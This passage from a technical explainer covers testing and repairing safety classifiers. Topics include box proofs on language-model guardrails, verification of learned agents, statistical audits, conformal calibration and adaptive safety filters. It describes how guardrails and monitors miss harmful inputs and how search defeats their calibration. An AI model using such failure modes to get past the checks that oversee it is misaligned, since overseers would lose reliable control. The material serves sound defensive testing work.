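The worst point in the box takes the lower limit of each coordinate with a positive weight and the upper limit of each coordinate with a negative weight. If its score, σ(z_min), is above the threshold, the guardrail labels every point in the box harmful. Otherwise, the worst point is a failure.

Kezins and colleagues trained three guardrails, based on two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, and on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They tried a single box around all the records and several smaller boxes around clusters of similar ones. They found a failure in every configuration, even for the Llama guardrail, which had caught all 100 harmful records in a test.

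The proof can fail because a box may include points that no text produces. For example, suppose a guardrail uses two activations, with weights 2 and −1, b = 0 and a threshold of 0.5. Two harmful texts have activations (1, 0) and (2, 3), so their sums are 2 and 1 and their scores are 0.88 and 0.73. The guardrail catches both. But the box around them includes the corner (1, 3), where the sum is −1 and the score is 0.27. The proof fails for this box even if no text ever has activations near that corner. With thousands of activations, a box has a vast number of such corners.

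The researchers reply that the failures are real, because several of the 10,000 harmful records themselves scored below the threshold. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. These scores show that all three guardrails miss some harmful text, but the researchers found those misses by scoring the records, which needs no proof. A box drawn around all 10,000 records must contain a failure if any of them scores below the threshold, so the proof adds nothing for the single boxes. The objection still applies to a smaller box around one cluster, unless one of the missed records lies inside it.

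The boxes also fit harmful text poorly. On records not used to build it, the GPT-2 box had a precision of 56%, so many of the records it enclosed were harmless. A perfect guardrail would label those safe and therefore fail the same proof. The Llama box enclosed only 23% of new harmful records, or at best 28% when split into smaller boxes, so even a successful proof would have left most new harmful text uncovered. It also would not have covered kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 records, which were all toxic language.

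Kezins and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can turn a point in activation space back into text. A tester therefore can't show the failure to human judges or use it directly as a training example.

### Mixture coverage

As an alternative to boxes, Kezins and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture, which describes the harmful activations as one or more overlapping bell-shaped clouds. A weighted sum of normally distributed numbers is itself normal, so the share of each cloud above the threshold has an exact formula:

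share = 1 − Φ( (ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − m) / s ).

Here τ is the threshold, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the sum for that cloud, and Φ is the normal distribution function. The coverage is the average of the shares, weighted by the size of each cloud. For a single cloud, coverage of 80% means m is 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold.

The table gives results at two thresholds. One balances the two kinds of error on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test records, and the other is low enough to catch all 100 harmful ones. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

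| Model | Harmful records caught, balanced threshold | Mixture coverage, balanced threshold | Mixture coverage, low threshold | Harmless records flagged, low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% | 3% |

The coverage figures describe the fitted clouds and are unreliable estimates of how much harmful text a guardrail catches. If a fifth of harmful records really scored below Llama's threshold, the chance that none of 100 random ones would score below it is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 5 billion. The researchers set the threshold at the lowest score among those same 100 harmful records, but this doesn't change the calculation. The clouds must therefore fit the real activations badly. One likely reason is that Llama has too many activations for the data to show how they vary together, so the researchers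 had to treat them as independent within each cloud.

The figure can also be too favourable. BERT's 100% coverage at its low threshold of 0.13 is rounded, because a bell curve never reaches zero. At least one of the 10,000 real records scored 0.070, below that threshold.

### Learned agents that never failed in testing

Proof works better on small networks with a few physical inputs, where the safety rule is easy to write down. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn by trial and error to reach a target without hitting obstacles. In the simpler of their two tasks, the agent moves on a grid, and sensors detect whether there is an obstacle in each of four directions. The rule is that the agent must not move towards an obstacle its sensors detect, and an agent that never breaks this rule can't collide.

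The tool ProVe works through the network layer by layer, computing the range of values each unit can take from the ranges of its inputs. The final range is often too wide, because the method ignores how the units depend on each other. In one small example, inputs between 0 and 1 give a computed output range of −5 to 9. This proves that the output never exceeds 10, but leaves open whether it always stays below 5. ProVe then splits the input region and repeats the calculation on each part. It keeps splitting each part until it has proved it safe or unsafe, or the part is too small to split further. The unsafe share of the total volume is the agent's adversarial rate.

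Corsi and colleagues tested 25 agents for about 120,000 actions each and saw no collisions. ProVe found that all 25 had inputs on which they would drive into an obstacle. The average adversarial rate for each random start of training was between 0.05% and 0.09%. When the researchers started the agents close to the inputs ProVe found, the collision rate was between 1.1% and 2.1%.

A uniform sample of 120,000 inputs would have hit an unsafe region covering 0.05% of the input space about 60 times. The tests probably found no failures because an agent following its own route rarely meets those inputs. The adversarial rate measures the volume of the unsafe region, so it doesn't predict how often an agent will fail in use. But a gust of wind, a faulty sensor or a new floor plan could put the agent somewhere its own route never would.

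The other task used a simulated wheeled robot with 15 distance readings and two numbers for its target's position. Five agents collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary runs. ProVe checked them against a limited set of rules, because no short list covers every possible collision. Starting near the failing inputs raised the collision rate to between 17% and 23%. When started near one agent's failing inputs, the other four agents still collided in only 1% to 3% of runs.

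So each agent had its own weak spots, and on the grid these moved between snapshots of the same agent taken late in training. A proof therefore applies only to the exact network the tester checked, not to a retrained version. Larger networks had higher adversarial rates on both tasks. For the robot, the average rose from 1.7% for the smallest networks to 4.6% for the largest, although agents of the same size varied a lot.

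### What a proof costs

The main limit on proof is computing time. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier's label can change within a given radius of an input is NP-complete. Running the classifier on a proposed input quickly shows whether the label changes, but no known method always finds such an input quickly. Proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete, so a short proof may not exist. Choosing weights that make the label constant around a single input belongs to a complexity class widely believed to be harder still.

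These results describe the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Counting failing inputs is harder than deciding whether any exist, and computing their exact share, as ProVe tries to do, is #P-complete. Corsi and colleagues therefore started with an approximate method and added a full formal analysis wherever the estimated share was below 1%.

Heuristic searches take much less computation than exact ones. Marro and Lombardi measured how close they come to the exact answer. They trained small networks, with about 2,000 to 80,000 weights, on handwritten digits and small photographs, and selected about 2,300 test images from each set. For each image, they took the closest label-changing input found by six attack methods or random noise, then ran an exact solver. The heuristic distance was on average 4.1% larger than the exact one for digits and 2.2% larger for photographs. A faster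 setting of the same attacks did about as well and took roughly 8 hours on a desktop computer. The whole study used about 45,000 processor-core hours.

The close match between heuristic and exact distances depends on pooling several methods. In the comparison by Croce and colleagues, a gradient search alone missed about half of the errors near one network's images, even with 10,000 starts. Removing random noise and a simple one-step attack from Marro and Lombardi's pool barely changed how closely the heuristic distances tracked the exact ones.

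The comparison is limited because it leaves out the images on which the exact solver didn't reach a proven optimum, on average 12% of the digits and 16% of the photographs, and the heuristics may do worse on those. The networks were also weak, and ordinary training gave at most 56% accuracy on the photographs. A pool of attacks can therefore give a good estimate of the distance to the nearest flip for a small network, but it can't prove that no closer flip exists.

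The computation required also explains why Kezins and colleagues checked only the last step of their guardrails. They report that exact solvers are impractical for deep transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Faster methods that pass bounds through the layers, as ProVe does, become too imprecise to be useful because errors build up along the way. As of May 2026, they describe proving a whole guardrail, from input to label, as an open problem.

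For smaller networks, a tester can use an existing solver instead of writing one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on eight teams whose tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The competition uses standard file formats for the network and the property to prove, so a tester can prepare a problem once and try it on several tools.

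## Estimating the false safe rate and flagging doubtful labels

A search or a solver can prove that a classifier makes false safe errors by finding one. It can't measure how common they are, because it targets inputs where errors are likely, regardless of how often those inputs occur in use. In the braking example, a search finds the false safe state at 20 m/s and 38.75 m whether drivers meet it daily or never. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) similarly argue in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that the smallest change that causes an error reveals little about how widespread errors are. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors, for example, needed only minutes to find an error in a classifier that rarely missed an injury in random samples.

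To estimate a rate, the tester has to draw inputs at random, with known probabilities.

### Auditing the inputs labelled safe

Once a classifier is in use, people usually look again only at the inputs it rejects. An audit takes a random sample of the inputs it labelled safe and sends them to the label source. Errors are often more common near the threshold, so the tester can divide the accepted inputs into score bands and sample each band separately. If band b holds N_b inputs, and k_b of the n_b inputs checked there are unsafe, the estimated number of false safe labels is

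T = Σ N_b k_b / n_b.

The estimate is sound if the tester fixes the bands in advance, draws at random within each band and has a reliable label source.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000,000 inputs safe, and 10,000 of them have scores near the threshold. The tester checks 500 from each band.

| Band | Inputs labelled safe | Checked | Unsafe | Estimated errors | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
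| Near the threshold | 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 400 | about 580 |
| Elsewhere | 990,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 | about 5,940 |

The limits come from the binomial method used earlier for test sets. With no errors in 500 checks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6%, or 5,940 errors in 990,000 inputs. The band where the audit found no errors could hold ten times as many as the band where it found all 20. Refusing the whole band near the threshold would remove an estimated 400 errors and 9,600 safe inputs, but the limit for the other band would still be 5,940.

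Confident errors are hard to rule out because even a tiny error rate can produce many errors across a huge number of inputs. The tester would have to check about 7,400 inputs in the second band without finding an error to bring the limit for that band down to 400.

The usual formula for a margin of error understates the uncertainty when a band has no observed errors. It adds up N_b² p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b over the bands, where p_b is the observed error rate, and takes the square root. Such a band adds nothing to the sum, so the formula gives 400 ± 172 errors in total. A safer method is to compute a 97.5% upper limit for each band and add the two limits, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 7,900 errors.

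An even split of the checks is also inefficient for estimating the total. The estimate's error is smallest when n_b is proportional to N_b √(p_b(1 − p_b)), a rule called Neyman allocation. Under this rule, the second band would get about 83% of the checks even if only one in 10,000 of its inputs were unsafe.

The false safe rate depends on the number of false safe labels, which the audit counts, and on the number of unsafe inputs the classifier caught. Suppose the classifier labelled another 100,000 inputs unsafe, and a second audit shows that 90% of them are. The estimated false safe rate is then 400/90,400, or 0.44%, if there are 400 false safe labels, and 8.1% if there are 7,900.

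As in a search, some of the 20 errors near the threshold may be due to incorrect labels rather than classifier mistakes, so the tester should recheck all 20 before scaling up their count to estimate the false safe rate.

### Importance sampling

A tester who can generate inputs, for example with a simulator, isn't limited to what the classifier has already received. Importance sampling draws more inputs from regions where errors seem likely, then gives each of them less weight. Let p be the distribution of inputs in use and q the one the tester draws from. The estimated share of all inputs that are false safe is

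(1/n) Σ e(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where e(xᵢ) is 1 for a false safe input and 0 for any other.

We can check the formula on the braking example, where false safe states make up 0.73% of all states. A tester who draws 1,000 states evenly finds about seven false safe states, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.27 percentage points. Suppose the tester instead draws half the states evenly and the other half only from states whose score is between 0 and 5 m. About 78 of the 1,000 are now false safe. Each has a weight of 0.093, so the estimate is 78 × 0.093/1,000, which is again 0.73%. The standard error falls to 0.08 points. A tester drawing all states evenly would need about 11,500 of them to get the same standard error.

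The method is unbiased only if q can produce every kind of false safe input and the tester knows both distributions. A tester who drew only from the band next to the boundary would miss every error outside it, and the standard error would not reflect the omission. Drawing half the states evenly avoids this, but a false safe state outside the band would have a weight of 2, about 21 times the weight of one inside, so a single confident error could change the estimate a lot. Webb and colleagues also note that importance sampling works poorly in many dimensions, so they use a different method.

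### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It needs a number that rises as an input gets closer to being an error. For false safe labels, the tester can use G(x) from the section on numerical search, the smaller of s(x) − τ and −h(x), which is positive exactly when x is false safe. For levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0,

P(G ≥ 0) = P(G ≥ L₁) × P(G ≥ L₂ given G ≥ L₁) × … × P(G ≥ 0 given G ≥ L_{K−1}).

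The version that Webb and colleagues adapted chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw N inputs from the distribution of interest and compute G for each.
2. Set the first level at the value that the top tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps. The rule for accepting a step keeps the inputs in their original proportions and rejects any step that falls below the level.
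5. Repeat with a higher level until it reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived.

For example, if a tenth of the inputs survive at each of five levels and 40% of the last group are errors, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or 4 in a million. With N = 1,000, its standard error would be about 22% of the estimate if the inputs at each level were independent. Copies of the same input resemble each other, so the true standard error is larger. Ordinary random sampling would need about 5 million inputs to reach 22%. With 100 steps per copy, splitting computes G about 500,000 times, and making the errors ten times rarer adds only one level.

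Webb and colleagues describe measurements that require only the network, such as how often a change of a given size flips a label. For false safe labels, computing G also requires the simulator, and 500,000 simulations may be too many. The tester can skip some of them because G is never larger than s(x) − τ. If that value is below the current level, the tester can reject the step without running the simulator.

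If there are no errors, the levels keep rising towards zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product drops below a chosen minimum, and report zero. That zero is a statistical estimate, not a proof that there are no errors. The sample can lose a small error region at an early level if the inputs around it have a low G, and confident errors may well lie in such regions.

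The estimate also depends on the distribution in step 1. If the tester samples uniformly within a small radius of one input, the result is the error rate near that input. To estimate the rate in deployment, the tester needs a realistic model of the inputs the classifier will receive.

### Ranking inputs by how easily their labels flip

Random checks among confident predictions rarely find an error. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, proposed a way to choose which of them to label first. If a classifier is very confident about an image but a tiny change flips its label, the confidence may be misplaced. Their method works on images without labels:

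1. Run Boundary Attack on every image and record the average change per pixel that flips the label.
2. Fit a smooth curve that predicts this change from the classifier's confidence.
3. Subtract the predicted change from the actual one.
4. Label the images with the lowest results, which needed much less change than their confidence predicts.

A classifier that is 80% confident should be wrong about 20% of the time, so some errors are expected. Bennette and colleagues therefore divided the number of errors found by the number expected, which is the sum of (1 − confidence) over the labelled images. If the classifier's confidence values are accurate, checking randomly chosen images should give a ratio of about 1.

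In one test, a network had to tell cats from dogs after training on data without black cats. The researchers drew 2,000 images that it labelled "cat" with more than 65% confidence, let each method choose 50 to label, and repeated this 1,000 times. The first errors the ranking found were mostly dogs with light fur or on a light background, which showed what the network had learned from the biased data.

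In *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) extended the method to lists of numbers. They trained a second network to imitate the classifier's confidence and used that network's gradients to find the changes.

| Task | Labels used | Errors found ÷ expected, distance ranking | Same ratio, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 20 | 4 | about 1 |
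| Cats and dogs | 50 | more than 2 | about 1 |
| Speech sounds | 50 | about 2 | 1 or slightly more for most, about 2 for one |
| Sentences about films | 50 | about 1 | below 1 |

In the image tests, the ranking found fewer errors per label than checking the least confident predictions, and fewer than an earlier search method that also tended to pick low-confidence images. It found more errors than random checks at similar levels of confidence. A method can find fewer errors but have a higher ratio of actual to expected errors. Suppose 20 predictions have an average confidence of 95%. One error is expected among them, so a ratio of 4 means four errors. At 67% confidence, a ratio of only 1 means six or seven errors in 20 predictions.

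The researchers had planted weaknesses in most of the classifiers, for example by biasing the training data, and they didn't test any trained to resist adversarial changes. In several tests, the ratio also fell as they labelled more images, so the ranking is best for the first few dozen labels.

In the worked audit, besides making the 500 random checks, a tester could rank a random subset of the 990,000 confident inputs and label the most suspicious ones. Any errors this finds are useful for repair, but they don't belong in the formula for T because the tester didn't draw them at random.

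### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold to meet a chosen error rate, whereas the methods so far estimate the error rate at a given threshold. In this subsection, a higher score means a more dangerous input, so the classifier labels an input safe when its score is below the threshold.

The tester collects n unsafe samples not used in training and sorts their scores. To pass at most a fraction δ of unsafe inputs, the tester sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With 999 samples and δ = 1%, k is 10, so the classifier labels an input safe only if its score is below the tenth lowest.

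If a new unsafe sample comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks in the combined set. It falls below the tenth lowest of the 999 scores only if it has one of the ten lowest ranks, which has a chance of 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only lower that chance.

This argument holds for any classifier, however good, as long as the 1,000 samples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. The tester also needs at least 1/δ − 1 unsafe samples, which is 99 when the limit δ is 1%.

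The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. With 999 samples, the true miss rate of a particular threshold will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. It is above 1% in about 46% of cases. A tester who wants to be 95% sure that the true miss rate is below 1% should use the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth.

The false safe rate is also an average over all kinds of unsafe input. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, point out that accurate predictions in common situations can offset bad ones in rare situations. For example, a car at a junction might turn left, turn right or drive straight on, and only the last may be dangerous. They therefore calibrate separately for each type of behaviour, which requires enough calibration samples of each type.

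### Why calibration fails for inputs chosen by search

A search violates the proof's condition that all ranks are equally likely, because it picks unsafe inputs for their low danger scores. Even a crude search does this. If each unsafe input has a 1% chance of passing and someone tries 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. If they keep only the inputs that pass, the classifier labels 100% of their collection safe.

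The same thing happens in the braking example. The score is d − L(v), and a high value means safe. To let only 1% of unsafe states pass, the tester would raise the threshold from 0 to about 0.77 m. The state at 20 m/s and 38.75 m still passes with a score of 1.25 m, although the car needs 40 m to stop. A search that climbs G can move straight to states like this one. The calibration would still be correct for unsafe states drawn evenly from the whole range.

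This can happen without an attack on the classifier. A robot's planner searches for actions that reach a goal quickly, and these may be the ones whose danger the classifier underestimates. Adding samples chosen for their difficulty to the calibration set also breaks the condition, because the set no longer matches the inputs in use.

### A monitor that flags its own doubtful predictions

Conformal methods can also flag single predictions as doubtful. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) builds monitors that use a few noisy measurements to predict whether a system will soon reach a dangerous state. The monitor for a helicopter model with 28 variables received only the altitude. The more accurate of the paper's two designs uses one network to reconstruct the system's recent states and another to label them.

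For each prediction, the monitor computes one p-value for "safe" and another for "unsafe". Each p-value is roughly the share of calibration samples that fit their true label worse than the new input fits the label being tested. A prediction is trustworthy when the chosen label has a high p-value and the other label has a low one. A small linear classifier learns which pairs of p-values tend to accompany errors and flags predictions with those pairs.

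The table gives the results for five of the six systems, each with 10,000 test samples.

| System | Accuracy | False safe labels flagged | All predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 98.42% | 81 of 91 | 10.0% |
| Coupled oscillators | 99.68% | 17 of 17 | 3.5% |
| Three water tanks | 98.93% | 52 of 56 | 10.5% |
| Enzyme model | 99.24% | 52 of 52 | 6.1% |
| Helicopter | 99.84% | 8 of 8 | 4.0% |

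Most flags were false alarms. For the helicopter, the monitor flagged about 400 predictions to catch 16 errors of both kinds. This is acceptable if a slower, exact check can handle the flagged cases, but disruptive if every flag triggers an emergency stop. For the pendulum, the monitor failed to flag ten false safe labels. A monitor that flags uncertain predictions can miss confident errors, which are also the hardest to find in an audit.

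Cairoli and colleagues then drew 50,000 new samples, kept those the monitor flagged, and added them with their true labels to the training and calibration sets. The average share of flagged predictions fell from 9% to 6%. They note that this step voids the conformal guarantee because the calibration set no longer matches the test set, but the results improved in practice. For the pendulum, the share of test samples whose true label was in the monitor's 95% prediction set rose from 94.9% to 97.3%.

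### What a fixed miss rate costs a robot

Calibration limits how many unsafe inputs pass, but a weak classifier can meet the limit only by refusing many safe inputs. Mootz and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation where a planner pushes a ball through a maze. Only the camera images show the position of a block in the maze. The filter checks each planned action and brakes instead if the danger score is too high.

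The researchers compared filters that each read one of three representations of the images. The first came from the planner's own model, trained without safety labels. The second came from the same kind of model, trained with safety labels as well. The third came from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated every filter to accept at most 2% of unsafe actions, using one unsafe action from each of 598 recorded runs so that the samples were independent.

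| Representation | Unsafe actions accepted | Accepted among those unsafe only because of the block | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Planner's, trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters had overall false safe rates close to 2%, as expected from the calibration. But the filter on the planner's representation accepted 15.3% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. That representation had discarded the block's position, the kind of loss described earlier for lossy encoders. The filter still met the overall limit because most unsafe actions involved the walls.

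Lowering the limit from 2% to 0.2% raised the share of safe actions refused from 16% to 28% with the separate encoder, and from 30% to 67% with the planner's own representation.

The researchers then ran the planner with each filter and without one. Without a filter, it reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the separate-encoder filter, it still reached 72% of the goals, and collisions fell to 6% for walls and 1% for the block. The filter on the planner's own representation cut wall collisions to 1%, but the planner reached only 39% of the goals. The calibration data came from random actions, so the 2% limit is not guaranteed to hold for actions the planner chooses. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to those actions for future work.

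### Filters that adapt while the robot moves

A fixed threshold is unreliable if conditions change after calibration. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the margin of caution at every step instead. It starts from a target error rate α and keeps a running value

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the last prediction was worse than the margin allowed and 0 if it wasn't, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. After an error, α_t falls and the margin grows. After a good prediction, α_t rises slightly and the margin can shrink. Over T steps, the share of errors differs from α by at most

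(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ)/(Tλ).

This holds for any sequence of inputs, even one that an adversary chooses. But it limits only the long-run average, so all the errors could come at the worst moments. With α = 20% and λ = 0.05, the formula gives 17/T, so the share of errors could still be 37% after 100 steps and 21.7% after 1,000.

The definition of an error matters even more. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that compares an action's learned safety value with an updated value after the next observation. When the learned value has recently overestimated safety, the filter hands control to a backup controller sooner. It had fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold in two simulated driving tasks. However, the guarantee covers the learned safety value, not true safety, and the researchers do not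 claim that the backup controller is safe.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show how that signal can fail. They trained a filter for a simulated car on normal ground, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Huriot and colleagues' filter didn't react when the car entered the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. Both of the filter's values came from the same wrong model and still agreed with each other. A filter that checks for disagreement among several networks also failed, because all of them made the same wrong prediction.

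Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the representation the model predicted with the one computed from the next camera image. A large gap shows directly that the model is wrong. The filter then uses the lowest safety value among all representations within a certain distance of the new prediction. In the slippery zone, this made the filter take over early enough to avoid the obstacle.

Cao and Bansal also tested their filter on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 120 recorded motions, half of which had originally failed, with each of four filters. When the camera images were delayed, their filter rescued twice as many of the failing motions as the next-best one. In a simulated task with a vase that the arm must not topple, their filter had fewer failures than Huriot and colleagues' filter but left more tasks unfinished. Cao and Bansal measure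 excess caution by unfinished tasks and spoiled successes and don't report the share of safe actions refused, so their results are hard to compare with those of Mootz and colleagues.

The formal guarantee for the robot arm is weak. With the settings used on the real arm, it says that, with a probability of at least 75%, the model's prediction error exceeds the distance that the filter considers on at most 45% plus 17/T of steps. The guarantee also assumes that new motions resemble the calibration motions, which may no longer be true once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal say that the method offers no formal guarantee of safety.

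*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) calibrates a filter for robots that interact with others. It likewise describes its guarantees as distributional, not worst-case, and suggests keeping a second, more conservative filter that takes over whenever the robot's inferences become unreliable.

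## Repairing the classifier and testing it again

Developers can remove false safe labels by moving the threshold or retraining the classifier. Either repair usually adds false unsafe labels, and the earlier test results no longer apply to the repaired classifier.

### Moving the threshold

The quickest repair is to raise the score required for a "safe" label without changing the model. In the braking example, requiring 2.5 m more distance removes every false safe state. The areas between the curves show how many safe states are labeled unsafe at this threshold and at two lower ones.

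| Threshold | False safe rate (share of unsafe states) | Share of safe states labelled unsafe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2.4% | 0% | 99.27% |
| 1 m | 0.72% | 0.60% | 99.36% |
| 2 m | 0.07% | 1.7% | 98.79% |
| 2.5 m | 0% | 2.4% | 98.33% |

At a threshold of 2.5 m, 1.67% of all states are false unsafe. Raising the threshold from 2 m to 2.5 m corrects the labels of 0.07% of the unsafe states but mislabels another 0.7% of the safe ones. By most measures this isn't worthwhile, but a developer may still want it if each false safe state can mean a crash. Accuracy doesn't help with this decision, because it peaks at a threshold of about 0.55 m, where the classifier still labels 1.3% of the unsafe states safe.

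A threshold works well here because every error has a score close to zero, but it works poorly for confident errors. For example, the car on a wet road, at 20 m/s and 45 m from the obstacle, has a score of 7.5. A threshold high enough to reject that state would also reject 9.5% of the states that are safe on a dry road.

### Penalising unsafe errors more heavily

Developers can also make a classifier more cautious by penalizing false safe labels more heavily than false unsafe ones during training. Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems*, tried this on a controller that adapts to the system it steers. A run counted as safe if the system stayed within one unit of its planned path for 40 seconds. The classifier predicted this from two uncertain properties of the system.

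The classifier learned from 250 simulations. The first 50 were random, and the rest came in batches of ten that the method chose close to the current learned boundary but not too close to one another. The researchers also had the true label of each of 36,400 grid points, so they could count the errors exactly. With equal penalties for both kinds of error, the classifier labelled 1.30% of the grid safe when it was unsafe and 1.28% unsafe when it was safe, a total error of 2.58%. With a penalty five times as high for labelling unsafe points safe, it made no errors of that kind, but it labelled 9.50% of the grid unsafe when it was safe.

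A separate validation set, as large as the training set, gave a similar result. False safe labels fell from 2.80% of the samples to zero, while the total error rose from 4.44% to 9.60%. On its own, finding no false safe labels in 250 samples would be weak evidence, because the true rate could still be 1.2%.

Quindlen and colleagues advise developers to raise the penalty only after collecting all their samples. The method picks new samples near the learned boundary, and a heavy penalty moves that boundary away from the true one, so later samples would be taken in the wrong place.

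### Searching for errors and retraining on them

The third repair is to feed the errors back into training. Phan and colleagues did this with their state classifiers for six systems: a model of a firing nerve cell, a pendulum on a cart, a quadcopter, a cruise control, a helicopter and a powertrain (here, an engine's fuel control). For example, the quadcopter's state is unsafe if the aircraft could hit the ground within 15 seconds.

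A network with three layers of ten units did well on four of the systems after training on 20,000 samples, but the helicopter and the powertrain needed more. With a million samples, false safe labels fell from 0.84% to 0.04% of all test samples for the helicopter and from 1.28% to 0.33% for the powertrain. Adding random samples can therefore be a good first repair when the simulator is fast.

To find the remaining errors, Phan and colleagues wrote a genetic search that they call a falsifier. The network's output F(s) lies between 0 and 1, and a state s is labelled unsafe when F(s) is at least 0.5. The true label b(s) is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one. The search looks for states with a low value of

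o(s) = 1 / (8 (F(s) − b(s))²).

An unsafe state gets a value of 12.5 if the output is 0.9, which is a correct label, and 0.15 if the output is 0.1, which is a confident error. Every wrong label gives a value of 0.5 or less. The formula needs only a true label, whereas the function G used earlier for numerical search also needs the simulator's margin. But the formula treats both kinds of error alike, so some of the search goes into false unsafe states, which the researchers discarded.

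The repair then runs in a loop:

1. Run the search and keep every false safe state it comes across, not just the worst ones.
2. Add these states to the training data with their correct label and adjust the network in small steps.
3. Measure the errors on 10,000 test samples.
4. Repeat until the search finds no false safe state.

The researchers ran the loop on four systems, leaving out the pendulum and the cruise control because they already had almost no false safe labels. For the nerve cell, the quadcopter and the helicopter, the search at first found hundreds or thousands of errors. After 5 to 10 rounds it found none, and the test found no false safe labels, though there were slightly more false unsafe ones.

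Repairing the powertrain classifier went badly. The search kept finding about 70 errors per round. After 150 rounds, the false safe share had fallen only from 0.33% to 0.15%, while the false unsafe share had risen from 0.48% to 2.89%. That is about 13 new false unsafe labels for each false safe label removed.

Phan and colleagues also tried moving the threshold from its starting value of 0.5 without retraining the classifier. In their convention, a lower threshold is stricter.

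| System | New threshold | False safe share of all samples | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cell | 0.06 | 0.10% to 0% | −0.37 points |
| Quadcopter | 0.16 | 0.04% to 0% | −0.12 points |
| Helicopter | 0.33 | 0.03% to 0.02% | +0.01 points |
| Powertrain | 0.34 | 0.33% to 0.21% | −0.1 points |

For the powertrain, adjusting the threshold added only about two false unsafe labels for each false safe label removed. The comparison with retraining is somewhat biased toward the threshold, because retraining removed more false safe labels, and each of the last ones removed usually adds the most false unsafe labels. Still, adjusting the threshold takes minutes, so it makes sense to try it first.

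These rates are shares of all test samples, not just the unsafe ones. In the retraining tests for the nerve cell, quadcopter and helicopter, half of the samples were unsafe, so a rate of zero means that none of about 5,000 unsafe states was classified as safe. If those samples were fresh, the upper limit on the false safe rate is about 0.06%. The powertrain's samples were spread evenly over its states, and the paper doesn't give the share that were unsafe. If a tenth were unsafe, the final 0.15% would be a false safe rate of 1.5%.

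### What the convergence theorem assumes

Phan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loop ends with no false safe states. The proof needs two assumptions. First, after each round, the network labels every unsafe training sample correctly, and its share of false unsafe states is no higher on the training samples than on new ones. Second, the search finds a false safe state whenever one exists.

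The proof rests on a standard result in learning theory. With a probability of at least 1 − η, the error on new samples is no more than the error on the training samples plus

√( (D(ln(2m/D) + 1) + ln(4/η)) / m ),

where m is the number of training samples and D measures how flexible the model is. By the first assumption, the network makes no false safe errors in training, so their share among new samples is at most this term. The term shrinks towards zero as m grows, and by the second assumption the search keeps supplying new samples for as long as any errors are left.

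The theorem does not guarantee a working repair. The standard result applies to samples drawn at random from the same source as the new ones, but the search deliberately picks samples that the network gets wrong. The share of errors can also approach zero without reaching it in any round, so some errors may remain. The term shrinks slowly too. If D were 1,000, a million samples would reduce it only to about 9%, and the paper calls such bounds very conservative. Finally, a network that labelled every state unsafe would meet the first assumption, so the theorem does not limit how many safe states are wrongly labelled unsafe.

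The theorem depends mainly on its second assumption, that the search finds an error whenever one exists. A genetic search can't guarantee this, though an exact solver can for a small network when a formula gives the true label. With such a search, the theorem would be unnecessary, because the first search that found nothing would prove that no errors remained. Phan and colleagues concede that their assumptions may be hard to guarantee in practice.

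### Why an empty search is weak evidence

The repair loop stops when the search finds no more adversarial inputs. Every completed repair therefore ends with an empty search, however many errors remain, so developers can't count that last result as a test.

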